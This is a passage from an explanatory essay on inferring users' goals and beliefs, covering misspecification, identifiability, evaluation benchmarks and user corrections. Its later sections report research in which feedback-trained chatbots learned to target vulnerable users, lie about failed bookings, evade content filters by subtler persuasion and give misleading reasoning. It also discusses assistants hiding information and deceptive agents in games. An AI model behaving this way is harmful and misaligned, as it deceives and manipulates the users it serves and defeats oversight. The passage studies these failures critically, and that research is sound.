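| Left out, β for contract seekers lowered to 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 | Never |

Raising the prior corrects the prediction of the first click but worsens the prediction of the second. Lowering β treats the contract seekers as careless people who open the wrong folder a third of the time. The resulting model predicts both clicks as well as the full model does, and its estimate of how many users want their mail is correct. But it assumes that every contract seeker knows where the contract is, so an assistant using it never gives the hint.

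### When several explanations fit equally well

Leaving out the misinformed seeker is a case of *misspecification*, in which no type in the model behaves as the real user does. The careless seeker illustrates a different fault, *non-identifiability*, in which several explanations fit the behaviour equally well and can't be told apart by collecting more observations of the same kind.

A different kind of observation can sometimes reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the designer records each person looking for three different documents in the Archive, and people who are wrong about one are wrong about all three. If the seekers were careless, about 4 per cent of them would open the Inbox first all three times. In the true mixture of informed and misinformed seekers, about 20 per cent would.

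Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that further observation cannot remove. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour, π, is p(R). They assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, the person could have any reward function, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

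Someone who opens the Inbox, searches it and finally finds the contract in the Archive might therefore be any of these people:

- They want the contract and were wrong about where it was.
- They want nothing, and their planner produces these clicks regardless.
- They want each of these clicks for its own sake, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They want to avoid each of these clicks, and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

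Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to work out π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. The last three explanations each consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

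A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For instance, it has to include how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information goes beyond what is in π, so the sensible explanation is longer. They present this step as a conjecture, but another of their results doesn't depend on it. If p and R explain the behaviour, so does the opposite reward, −R, paired with a planner that reverses any reward it is given and then acts as p would. This second explanation is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish a goal from its opposite.

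They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which the observer cannot get from behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have concluded that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his cards are better. We could tell which it was if we could see how she reached the decision and knew what the steps in her head stood for. Seeing her play in other situations would help too, but only because we already make so many assumptions when we interpret her behaviour.

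The user models described so far all contain assumptions of this kind. A positive β rules out people who systematically choose the worst action, a fixed penalty per click rules out people who enjoy clicking, and the list of goals rules out nearly all other explanations of behavior. So the theorem is an objection to learning a person's goals and biases together from recordings alone, but not to inverse planning with a designed model.

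Asking the user helps, but an answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that people know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is safe for "Are you looking for the contract?" but weaker for broad questions about values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers to such questions can depend on the order in which they are asked.

### How far a small error can spread

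The assumptions that remove the ambiguity can be wrong. Nobody expects a model of human choice to be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions about what people want.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a model can describe a person's behavior almost perfectly and still get their goal badly wrong. The paper measures the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's and grows as its predictions get worse. It proves that when actions can vary continuously, as with a joystick, there is a possible person for whom this happens, whatever set of actions was recorded.

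In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer infers the person's goal parameter θ from that choice. The observer's model is correct except for people with θ below 0.001, who are a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that this error hardly changes the overall probabilities. But if the one recorded choice lies inside it, that choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is near zero, and an observer relying on the model misses this evidence completely.

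Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, because the oddity has to coincide exactly with the data. They also prove a more hopeful result for people whose behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the goal parameters. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

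(2 / c) × (average KL divergence in the situations the person meets)

where c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Halving the error in the model therefore halves this limit. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, so a designer can't take it for granted.

They also calculated an upper limit on the divergence when the model has the wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.95 for the person and 0.94 for the model, the limit is about 13. A model with a divergence that large would assign almost no probability to the person's actual choices, so the limit is too loose to be reassuring about any particular assistant.

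Their experiments are better support. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or were short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the bias did. Another experiment used data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the "true" human. As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect player to the imitation, the observer's estimates of where the players were trying to land became more accurate. In each of these experiments the observer had to infer a single number, which leaves less room for strange errors than inferring a whole reward function.

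#### A disagreement about what counts as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error in an inferred reward function by the distance between its parameters and the true ones. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing the person's preferences. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs reverses every preference but barely moves the parameters. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

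By this measure, even the smallest error in the discount factor can cause an error of at least 0.5, which means the two reward functions are almost unrelated. Suppose, for example, that a user with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a bonus of 90 for entering a folder and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. When the user enters, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it cancels the bonus, and the user behaves as if neither existed. With a discount factor of 0.89, the penalty is worth only 89, so each visit has a net reward of 1. If the bonus and penalty are a hundred times larger, the net reward is 100. An assistant with a slightly wrong discount factor may therefore treat two reward functions as very different even though the user would behave the same under both. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world.

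They also show that no method based on softmax choice can guarantee a good inference if the observed behaviour may differ slightly from what the model predicts. Someone who barely prefers one outcome acts almost the same as someone who barely prefers the other, even though they rank the outcomes in opposite order. If both people are nearly indifferent, confusing them does little harm, and the measure exaggerates the problem because it ignores how much is at stake. The mistake is more serious when people care a great deal but choose so erratically that their choices don't reveal it.

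A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm in Skalse and Abate's analysis, where the observer knows the person's behaviour completely and is free to choose the size of the rewards. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the rewards, so an observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large and still ranks everything correctly. β made a great difference in the contract example because the office assistant has seen only one or two clicks and has fixed the penalty for a click at 1, so a wrong β makes it too sure or not sure enough.

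Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including those with enormous bonuses that cancel out, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens with fairly natural biases and a few unknown parameters. An assistant that chooses among a short list of goals is closer to Hong and colleagues' case because its list excludes the strange reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that such a restriction might avoid their negative results, as long as the user's true reward function is still on the list. The office assistant failed a version of that condition when its model left out the misinformed seeker.

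*Human irrationality* (2021) compares an observer that knows which bias a simulated person has with one that always assumes softmax choice. Assuming the wrong kind of person hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did, and it is a more ordinary mistake than getting a parameter slightly wrong. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to take into account. The observer that assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one.

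Another option is to learn the biases from data instead of guessing them. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that some misspecification will always remain, except in very narrow tasks.

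### Checks in order of difficulty

The easiest check is to fit the model to some users and calculate the probability it gives to the actions of others. The test has to use different people because a model can predict someone's next click from their habits while being wrong about their reasons. The model should also predict better than a count of how often each action occurs. In the contract example, 43 of every 100 users who open the Inbox go on to search it. The model with the adjusted prior predicts 26, and chance alone would rarely move the number by more than nine, so it fails the check. The careless-seeker model passes, but Milli and Dragan found with their robots that better predictions don't always bring better inferences about goals.

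The next check is *calibration*. When the assistant assigns a goal a probability of 0.77, the user should have that goal about 77 per cent of the time. Without the misinformed type, the assistant assigns mail readers a probability of 0.77 when their true share is 54 per cent. Designers can often check goals this way because a finished task shows what the user wanted, but to check beliefs they have to ask people. The careless-seeker model is perfectly calibrated on goals but gives misinformed users zero probability. Asking the users who opened the Inbox where they expected the contract to be would show that a third of them were misinformed.

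Calibration alone is not enough, because an assistant that ignores every click and always reports the correct prior is perfectly calibrated. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses research on metacognition to draw a related distinction between how confident someone is and how well they can tell their correct judgements from their mistakes. An assistant needs to be able to tell the two apart in its own judgements to know when to ask or hold back.

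A designer can then compare the assistant with one that knows the user's true type and one that infers nothing. With the rewards from the contract example, and assuming that the hint is still worth 3 after the user has searched, the averages per user are:

| Assistant | Reward |
|---|---|
| Knows the user's true type | 0.60 |
| Infers the type, with all three types in its model | 0.27 |
| Infers the type, with the misinformed seeker left out | 0 |
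| Infers nothing and acts on the prior | 0 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is the most an assistant could gain by inferring what kind of user it is helping. That difference was almost zero in Lin and colleagues' maze, but it is large here. The third assistant gains none of it, even if its designer has adjusted β until its predictions look perfect.

The comparison works only if the test includes users whom the model leaves out. If the designer simulates users only from the assistant's own two types, nobody needs the hint, all the assistants score 0, and the test doesn't reveal the omission. The tests in *More Than Irrational* have this weakness. Having someone else write the simulated users is better. Designers can also remove a type on purpose to see how much worse the model performs without it. Ying and colleagues, for example, compared their model of the player looking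 for keys with one in which the player always knows where the keys are, and one in which the player can't plan and just moves closer to the goal.

The last check is to test the assistant with people. The researchers gave goals to the 12 students who used MindZero's helper and the 16 people who built houses with AssistanceZero. Such a test can show that the assistant copes with human ways of pursuing a goal, but it can't reveal a goal that the model of the user leaves out, and it will rarely reveal a false belief that the model leaves out. To find those, people have to bring their own work. Mirsky and colleagues add that people can succeed at the task and still have lasting misconceptions or depend too much on the assistant, so it's also worth testing what people can do afterwards without help.

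### Answering questions about a person and adapting to them

Developers of language models often replace these checks with a question-and-answer test, in which the model reads about Sally and her toy and says where she will look. Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that such benchmarks are broken for language models. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to describe what someone thinks, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to use that knowledge when deciding what to do. An assistant could correctly answer that a user thinks the contract is in the Inbox, but still just search the Inbox again when that user asks it to.

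*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. For the literal questions, 14 language models read part of a conversation and chose the right description of a speaker's beliefs, desires or other mental states. Most got at least 80 per cent right. For the functional questions, the models saw only a description of the speaker's mental state and had to pick which of four continuations followed. Most scored around or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with about 83 per cent, and weaker models improved by up to 76 points when given its reasoning.

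Part of this contrast comes from the design. The researchers withheld the conversation in the functional questions so that models couldn't match topics. The models did better as more of it was restored, and a real assistant would have it. The wrong options were also written to resemble the right one, and scores below chance suggest that they misled the models. A domain expert answered a small sample perfectly, so the questions can be answered, but human verifiers approved only 54.3 per cent of the full set they checked. Predicting what someone will say next is also not the same as helping them.

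#### Requests that rest on a mistake

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants' help more directly. In one of its examples, a programmer sees an error message about a missing Python package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. In another, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One language model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch. A better answer would explain that the paste doesn't belong in the pot.

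Such requests seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined records of programmers working with AI agents and judged about 47 per cent of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of those cases. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, and an incomplete instruction doesn't always come from a false belief.

The benchmark itself has 390 invented cases from programming, education, cooking and other cultural matters, and personal preferences. A model sees what the user saw and what they asked for. In one condition, separate requests ask it to describe the user's belief, describe the user's background, and solve the problem. In the other, a single request tells it to work out the belief and background and use them in the solution. These are average scores out of 100, with the four areas weighted equally:

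| Model | Solution, asked separately | Solution, told to use the user's belief | The same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

The models could evidently infer the user's belief to some extent, but didn't do so unless told to. A general prompt to think step by step didn't work as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 with it. Ruan and colleagues also gave models either the user's true belief and background or those of a different user. The correct information generally improved the solutions, and the wrong information made them worse on average. This usefully extends the comparison between an assistant and one that knows the user's true type, because it also shows that the model was using the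 information.

Every case in the benchmark contains a mistaken belief, though, so an instruction to think about what the user believes also suggests that something is wrong with the request. The benchmark also can't penalise a model for treating every user as mistaken. In the contract example, such a model would give everyone the hint, at a loss of 1 for each user who didn't need it. A fair test would include the same requests from people who are right. The large gain from earlier conversation is also hard to interpret, because the conversation gives information about the problem as well as about the user. A language model grades each solution, and no real or simulated user responds to it. The grader usually agreed with human graders, but it was Qwen3.8, one of the models being tested.

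Training can make the behaviour more common. Ruan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding it for correctly describing the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. In ten-turn conversations, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in all four areas, including cooking and culture, which the training cases did not cover.

Adapting to a person also takes longer than one reply. Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing assistants over time and with different people, to see whether they anticipate needs, ask for clarification and recover from misunderstandings. The psychologist Geoff Bird similarly called for abandoning inadequate tests at a 2026 workshop on theory of mind and AI. He regards the core of theory of mind as the ability to apply what one learns about a person in one situation to other situations.

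### Noticing a poor fit during use

Even with careful tests, some users will be of a type that nobody included. The assistant can prepare for them by inferring β along with the type. In robotics, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning From Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Fisac and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of people who want something outside the robot's list of possibilities.

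Suppose the assistant whose model lacks the misinformed type starts with a probability of 0.90 that a user's β is 2.5 and 0.10 that it is 0, which would make the user's clicks random. Three times, the user opens the Inbox first, and it later turns out that they wanted a document from the Archive. Such a click has a probability of 0.12 if β is 2.5 and 0.5 if β is 0. The assistant's probability that the user's clicks are random therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.32 after the first occasion, 0.66 after the second and 0.89 after the third.

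The next time this user opens the Inbox, the assistant assigns the mail reader a probability of only 0.34, barely above the prior of 0.3. With β fixed at 2.5, it would have assigned 0.77. Clicks that the model can't explain now have little effect on the assistant's estimate, so it goes back to doing whatever is best for users in general. This helps protect against a robot arm pushing towards the wrong object, or an assistant archiving someone's mail by mistake.

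Inferring a low β does not help the misinformed user, who still doesn't get the hint they need. It also makes someone who lacks a fact look careless, as in the mazes of Pöppel and Kopp. A low β is more useful as a reason to ask an open question, or to tell the designer that a type is missing, than as a conclusion about the user. The assistant should also estimate β separately for each kind of task. Otherwise, a few odd searches for contracts could make it ignore what the same person does with their calendar.

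### Letting users correct the model

Users can often tell that an assistant has misjudged them long before it shows in the statistics. SAMI, a social agent at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets them report such mistakes. It uses the posts in which students on an online master's course in computer science introduce themselves to connect those with similar interests, and has served more than 11,000 people over ten semesters. Kim, Islam and Goel describe the system in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They report that users frequently asked to change what it had recorded about them, sometimes because the language model had misread a post and sometimes because their circumstances had changed.

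In their example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI recommends people in Seoul. When the student objects, a second layer of the program goes through a description of SAMI's steps and traces the error to the step that picks out facts from the post. It then replaces Seoul with Atlanta and tells the student which phrase SAMI had misread. This explanation lets the student check that the program fixed the right thing, but it is useful only if it describes what the program really did. Mirsky and colleagues warn that people can accept a fluent explanation even when it doesn't.

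A home city is easy to correct because SAMI already has a place to record it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an assistant must also recognise when its model cannot represent what a person is trying to teach it. If the office assistant showed its guess, "You are reading your mail", a misinformed user could reject it. The assistant would then conclude that the user was an informed contract seeker, the only other type it has, and would still say nothing. The correction would help only if the user could add a reason in their own words and the assistant, perhaps with a language model, could turn that reason into a new type.

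The assistant also has to interpret different corrections differently. Users are the best authority on whether they want the contract, but when they say that it is in the Inbox, they are telling the assistant what they believe. An assistant that simply copied this statement into its records, as SAMI rightly does with a home city, would lose the contract's actual location, which is the one fact the user needed from it.

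## Manipulation by the assistant and by the user

An assistant can use a model of how a person will respond to pursue whatever objective it has. In the contract example, the assistant gets a reward of 3 for telling a misinformed user where the contract is, so it gives the hint once that type is probable enough. Suppose its maker instead rewarded it for every minute the user spent in the program. The types, the action likelihoods and the posterior would stay the same, but the assistant would now do best to withhold the hint from misinformed seekers in particular, because they would keep searching the longest. Both assistants would score the same on tests of prediction and calibration.

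Ward (2025) writes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that greater theory of mind may help AI systems cooperate with people but may also lead to deception and manipulation. Deception and manipulation can arise without anyone intending them when training rewards an assistant for its users' approval and some users approve of things that harm them.

### Training on users' approval

Companies have a reason to train chatbots on their users' ratings, because those ratings are free and paid raters are expensive. But a user may rate a reply highly because it flatters them, because its harm comes later, or because they can't see what the chatbot did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

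The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied their ratings. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. There were four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy**: the user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs.
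- **Booking**: the user asks for a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice**: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- **Politics**: the user asks a question that gives away their political opinion.

In the first experiments, all the simulated users were susceptible, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

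Not everyone who talks to a chatbot therapist would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues then varied the share of susceptible users. Each user came with a background text, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

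A calculation with invented numbers shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose that ordinary users approve of sound advice with probability 0.8 and of harmful encouragement with probability 0.1, while for susceptible users the figures are 0.3 and 0.9:

| What the chatbot does | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
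| Encourages everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises average approval by only 0.012, but training that maximises approval still favours it. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, sound advice would win more approval unless over 54 per cent of users were susceptible. A chatbot that can tell users apart gains approval by encouraging any user who is more than 54 per cent likely to be susceptible, so in this example a minority is at risk only because the chatbot can recognise its members. Three independent cues, each four times as common among susceptible users, are enough to raise that probability from 2 per cent to above 54 per cent.

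The language model didn't have to do this arithmetic, and nobody gave it an explicit user model. The dashboard study by Chen, Wu and colleagues showed that chat models can represent their users without one. But the two groups in the simulation were probably easier to tell apart than real people, because a language model had written their backgrounds to differ in this respect. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems likely, but their study doesn't show how well a chatbot could identify those users.

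### Fixes that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Most of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the tests could not distinguish the model that targeted 2 per cent of users from the original.

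They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users may never suspect this kind of manipulation, whereas they would discover a lie about a flight booking by the time they reached the airport.

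Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues let a model write down its reasoning before replying, after training it with users of whom 10 per cent were susceptible. The text almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this text may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

### When agreement looks like evidence

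A chatbot that always agrees can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, if the user mistakes its agreement for an independent judgement. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that their contract allows early cancellation. They believe the chatbot judges the question independently and is right 80 per cent of the time. They ask it, and it agrees. By Bayes' rule, they should now be 86 per cent sure. If they ask twice more in different words and count each answer as independent evidence, they reach 99 per cent.

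A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user thinks would have given the same answers if the contract had said the opposite, so the user should have stayed at 60 per cent. If they suspected that half of its answers were mere agreement, one confirmation should have raised their confidence only to 69 per cent. The user made this mistake because their model of the chatbot is misspecified, as it leaves out the possibility that the chatbot agrees regardless of the facts.

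To agree with a user, a chatbot needs information about the user's opinion. In the political conversations, the way the user asked the question revealed that opinion, so a user could protect themselves by asking neutrally. This protection would be weaker with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, because those may already have revealed the user's opinion. Williams and colleagues suggest that memory could also have a worse effect, in which users' ratings might train a chatbot, perhaps without the users meaning to, to behave harmfully only with people who have their particular profile. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input, but they did not test whether it happens.

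### Hiding things from a user who shares the assistant's goal

Giving the assistant the user's own goal would remove the reward for flattery, but the assistant might still gain by hiding options. Suppose a search returns the final version of a contract and two drafts, and the user wants one of the three, which is worth 2 to them while the others are worth nothing. If they choose by softmax with a β of 1, they pick the right document 79 per cent of the time. If the assistant shows only one document, the user gets the right one whenever the assistant has guessed correctly. An assistant that is more than 79 per cent sure therefore does better by hiding the other two, even though it has the same goal as the user.

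*Observation interference* is any action that withholds or distorts what the user would otherwise have seen. In this example, the assistant has an incentive to interfere because the user makes mistakes. With a very large β, the user would always pick the right document from the full list, and hiding the others could only do harm. So the assistant's estimate of how reliably the user chooses also determines how much it lets the user see, and an estimate that is too low would lead the assistant to hide too much.

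If the assistant is 85 per cent sure that a user doesn't want a draft, hiding the drafts helps on average, but 15 per cent of users can't find their document and may conclude that it doesn't exist. The assistant also stops learning, because everyone clicks on the only result whatever they wanted. It could instead list the most likely document first, with the others below it, which would still guide users but let them overrule the guess.

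An assistant might also hide something in order to learn what the user wants. Suppose an office has a colour printer and a black-and-white one, and the colour printer is out of paper. If people see a warning about this, everyone uses the black-and-white printer, and the assistant can't tell who wanted colour. If the assistant hides the warning, the people who want colour will try the colour printer, and the assistant will know it is worth ordering paper. This incentive disappears if the assistant can ask people what they want.

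### Altering what users see so that they believe the truth

The assistant in *Assisted Perception* helped people by altering what they saw to bring their belief about the state of the world as close as possible, in KL divergence, to its own estimate.

The assistant can learn how a user perceives the world from earlier attempts at the task. After each attempt, it asks the user what they were trying to do, then uses inverse planning to look for the way of perceiving the world that would make their actions sensible given that goal.

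Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In one, a version of *Lunar Lander*, players had to keep the craft level as it came down. Players tended to land at an angle, and the assistant inferred that they underestimated small tilts, so it exaggerated the on-screen tilt indicator by a different amount for each player. If a player perceives only two thirds of the tilt shown, for instance, the assistant would show 15 degrees when the true tilt is 10. Players kept the craft significantly more level with this help.

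Another task was a driving game in which the video kept freezing. The assistant replaced the frozen picture with its prediction of what the road looked like at that moment. People drove significantly better and said they felt more in control.

The researchers couldn't measure what the participants believed, so the improvement may have had another cause. They could check the beliefs of simulated users finding their way around a house. With help, the probability these users gave to their true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49 (geometric means).

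#### What separates this from manipulation

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for deception: the deceiver gains by it, the victim comes to believe something false about the deceiver, this belief leads the victim to act against their own interest, and the victim doesn't model the deceiver deeply enough to see through the trick. The exaggerated tilt indicator doesn't fit this definition, because it gives the player a more accurate belief and a better landing. But the definition depends on the result, which a user can't judge in advance. Three other tests are easier to apply when designing an assistant.

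The first is *accuracy*. The method aims for it directly, but measures it only against the assistant's own estimate. If the predicted video leaves out a bend, the driver sees a straight road. A true statement can also be manipulative. The weather in New York may really have been bad when the chatbot mentioned it, but the chatbot chose that fact to discourage a booking. The objective in *Assisted Perception* doesn't refer to the user's actions, so it doesn't reward any particular decision, which is a better safeguard against manipulation than truth alone.

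*Consent* is hard to assess. The susceptible users approved of the therapist's encouragement, but they hadn't agreed to a chatbot that picks out people who are easily swayed. One useful test is whether the help would still work if the assistant explained its rule. The lie about the booking would stop working as soon as the chatbot explained it. But drivers use car mirrors that make other cars look further away than they are, even with a warning engraved on the mirror. A player could likewise agree to an indicator that exaggerates, although they might then start to correct for the exaggeration. The method assumes that users don't adapt in this way, but the researchers report that adaptation tends to improve performance.

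The last test is whether the user can notice what the assistant is doing. In *Lunar Lander*, the assistant could change only the indicator, so the player could compare it with the craft, which still appeared at its true angle. In the driving game, the prediction replaced the whole picture, and in the booking conversations, the user never saw the error. This test is probably the most valuable one for a designer, because a user who can compare the altered version with the original can catch an inaccurate estimate and withdraw their consent.

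### Users who hide what they want

Users can also mislead an assistant. In an interview, AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), the researcher Nitay Alon says his son gave him the idea of studying this. When the boy was about four, Alon asked whether he would rather watch television or have a bedtime story. The boy guessed that his father wanted to know which one to threaten to take away later, so he lied and said that he disliked television and that stories were his favourite.

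Alon and colleagues turned the idea into an economic model in 2023. A seller watches a buyer's choices to work out which item the buyer prefers. A buyer who can predict how the seller will interpret those choices feigns interest in the item they like less. AIhub's interview gives the example of a shopper who pretends to prefer oranges over apples to get a discount coupon.

Suppose the seller starts with even odds and expects buyers to choose their favourite fruit 90 per cent of the time. If the buyer picks oranges, the seller becomes 90 per cent sure that the buyer prefers oranges. A seller who also models the buyer's reasoning knows that an apple lover would pick oranges too. If apple lovers and orange lovers are equally likely to pick oranges, the choice is no evidence of preference, and the seller stays at even odds. Alon measures this scepticism by the KL divergence between the seller's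 probabilities before and after the choice, which is 0.37 for the first seller and zero for the second.

The sceptical seller can't be fooled, but also no longer learns from buyers' choices. A buyer who honestly prefers oranges can't show it, because their choices look the same as a deceptive buyer's. Ignoring this evidence is still the correct response to buyers who would fake it.

Whether users have a reason to mislead the assistant depends on whose goals it serves. Someone looking for a contract gains nothing by pretending to want their mail, but someone shopping with an assistant that also helps set prices gains by hiding how much they want something. An assistant that uses what it learns against its users gives them a reason to mislead it, which makes its inferences worse even when it is trying to help.

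### Noticing that nobody on the list would act like this

The sceptical seller could respond sensibly because they understood the trick. An agent that models others less deeply can't do this, because an agent in an interactive POMDP can represent only agents that reason at lower levels than its own. Alon and colleagues ask whether such an agent can still protect itself, and they propose adding an alarm to the usual inference, along with a protective policy for when the alarm goes off. The aleph (ℵ) in the name of their framework, ℵ-IPOMDP, refers to agents outside the agent's model.

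The alarm can reveal that a type is missing from the agent's list, which the posterior alone cannot do. It tests each listed type separately. First it simulates 200 sequences of behaviour by that type and checks whether the observed sequence looks typical of them, for example by compressing all the sequences with an ordinary file-compression program. If the observed sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive or too varied for that type. Then the alarm checks whether the agent's total reward so far is within the range expected with that type. A type that fails either check is permanently ruled out. Once every type has failed, the agent stops using its posterior and switches to the protective policy.

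#### The ultimatum game

In the first of two games, a sender divides one unit of money with a receiver in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks there are two kinds of sender. Strategic senders start low and raise their offers when the receiver rejects them, up to a limit. Random senders make any offer with equal probability, so the receiver gains nothing by rejecting one and should accept every offer.

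A scheming sender can exploit this by starting with a fairly high offer. A strategic sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. No single offer can expose the sender, because a random sender might make any of them. In simulations, the sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

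With the alarm in place, the receiver rejects every further offer once no type on its list fits. The sender knows how the alarm works and tries not to set it off, so it has to vary its offers and let the receiver's total stay close to what a random sender would have given. In one setting, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

A smaller gap doesn't always leave the victim better off. Without the alarm, the receiver got about 0.1 per round. Against a sender content to keep little for itself, most settings of the alarm improved on this, and the best doubled it. Against a greedier sender, only one combination of settings improved on it, and with the others the game broke down and both sides lost. Alon and colleagues see this breakdown as deterrence, since a sender who expects it has less reason to deceive. But deterrence only works on people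 who know about the threat, and few users of an assistant would know how its alarm works.

#### The zero-sum game

In the second game, one player picks a row and the other a column, again for 12 rounds. Chance selects one of two tables at the start. The row player may know which, but the column player never does. The table shows what the row player wins and the column player loses:

| Game | Row | Left | Middle | Right |
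|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the first table applies, a straightforward row player picks the top row, which is better on average. The column player infers from this that the first table applies and picks the middle column, losing nothing. A deceptive row player instead picks the bottom row, as if the second table applied. The column player then picks the left column and loses 4.

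A column player who reasons one level further sees through the bluff and picks the right column, so the bluffer loses 2. The bluffer can't represent such an opponent and treats that player's choices as mistakes. With the alarm, the bluffer notices that the choices don't fit its model of the opponent and switches to *minimax*, which means picking the row whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the top row, which an honest player would also pick. The column player adapts and both end up with zero, so the alarm has protected the bluffer from a better deceiver.

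### What a false alarm costs an honest user
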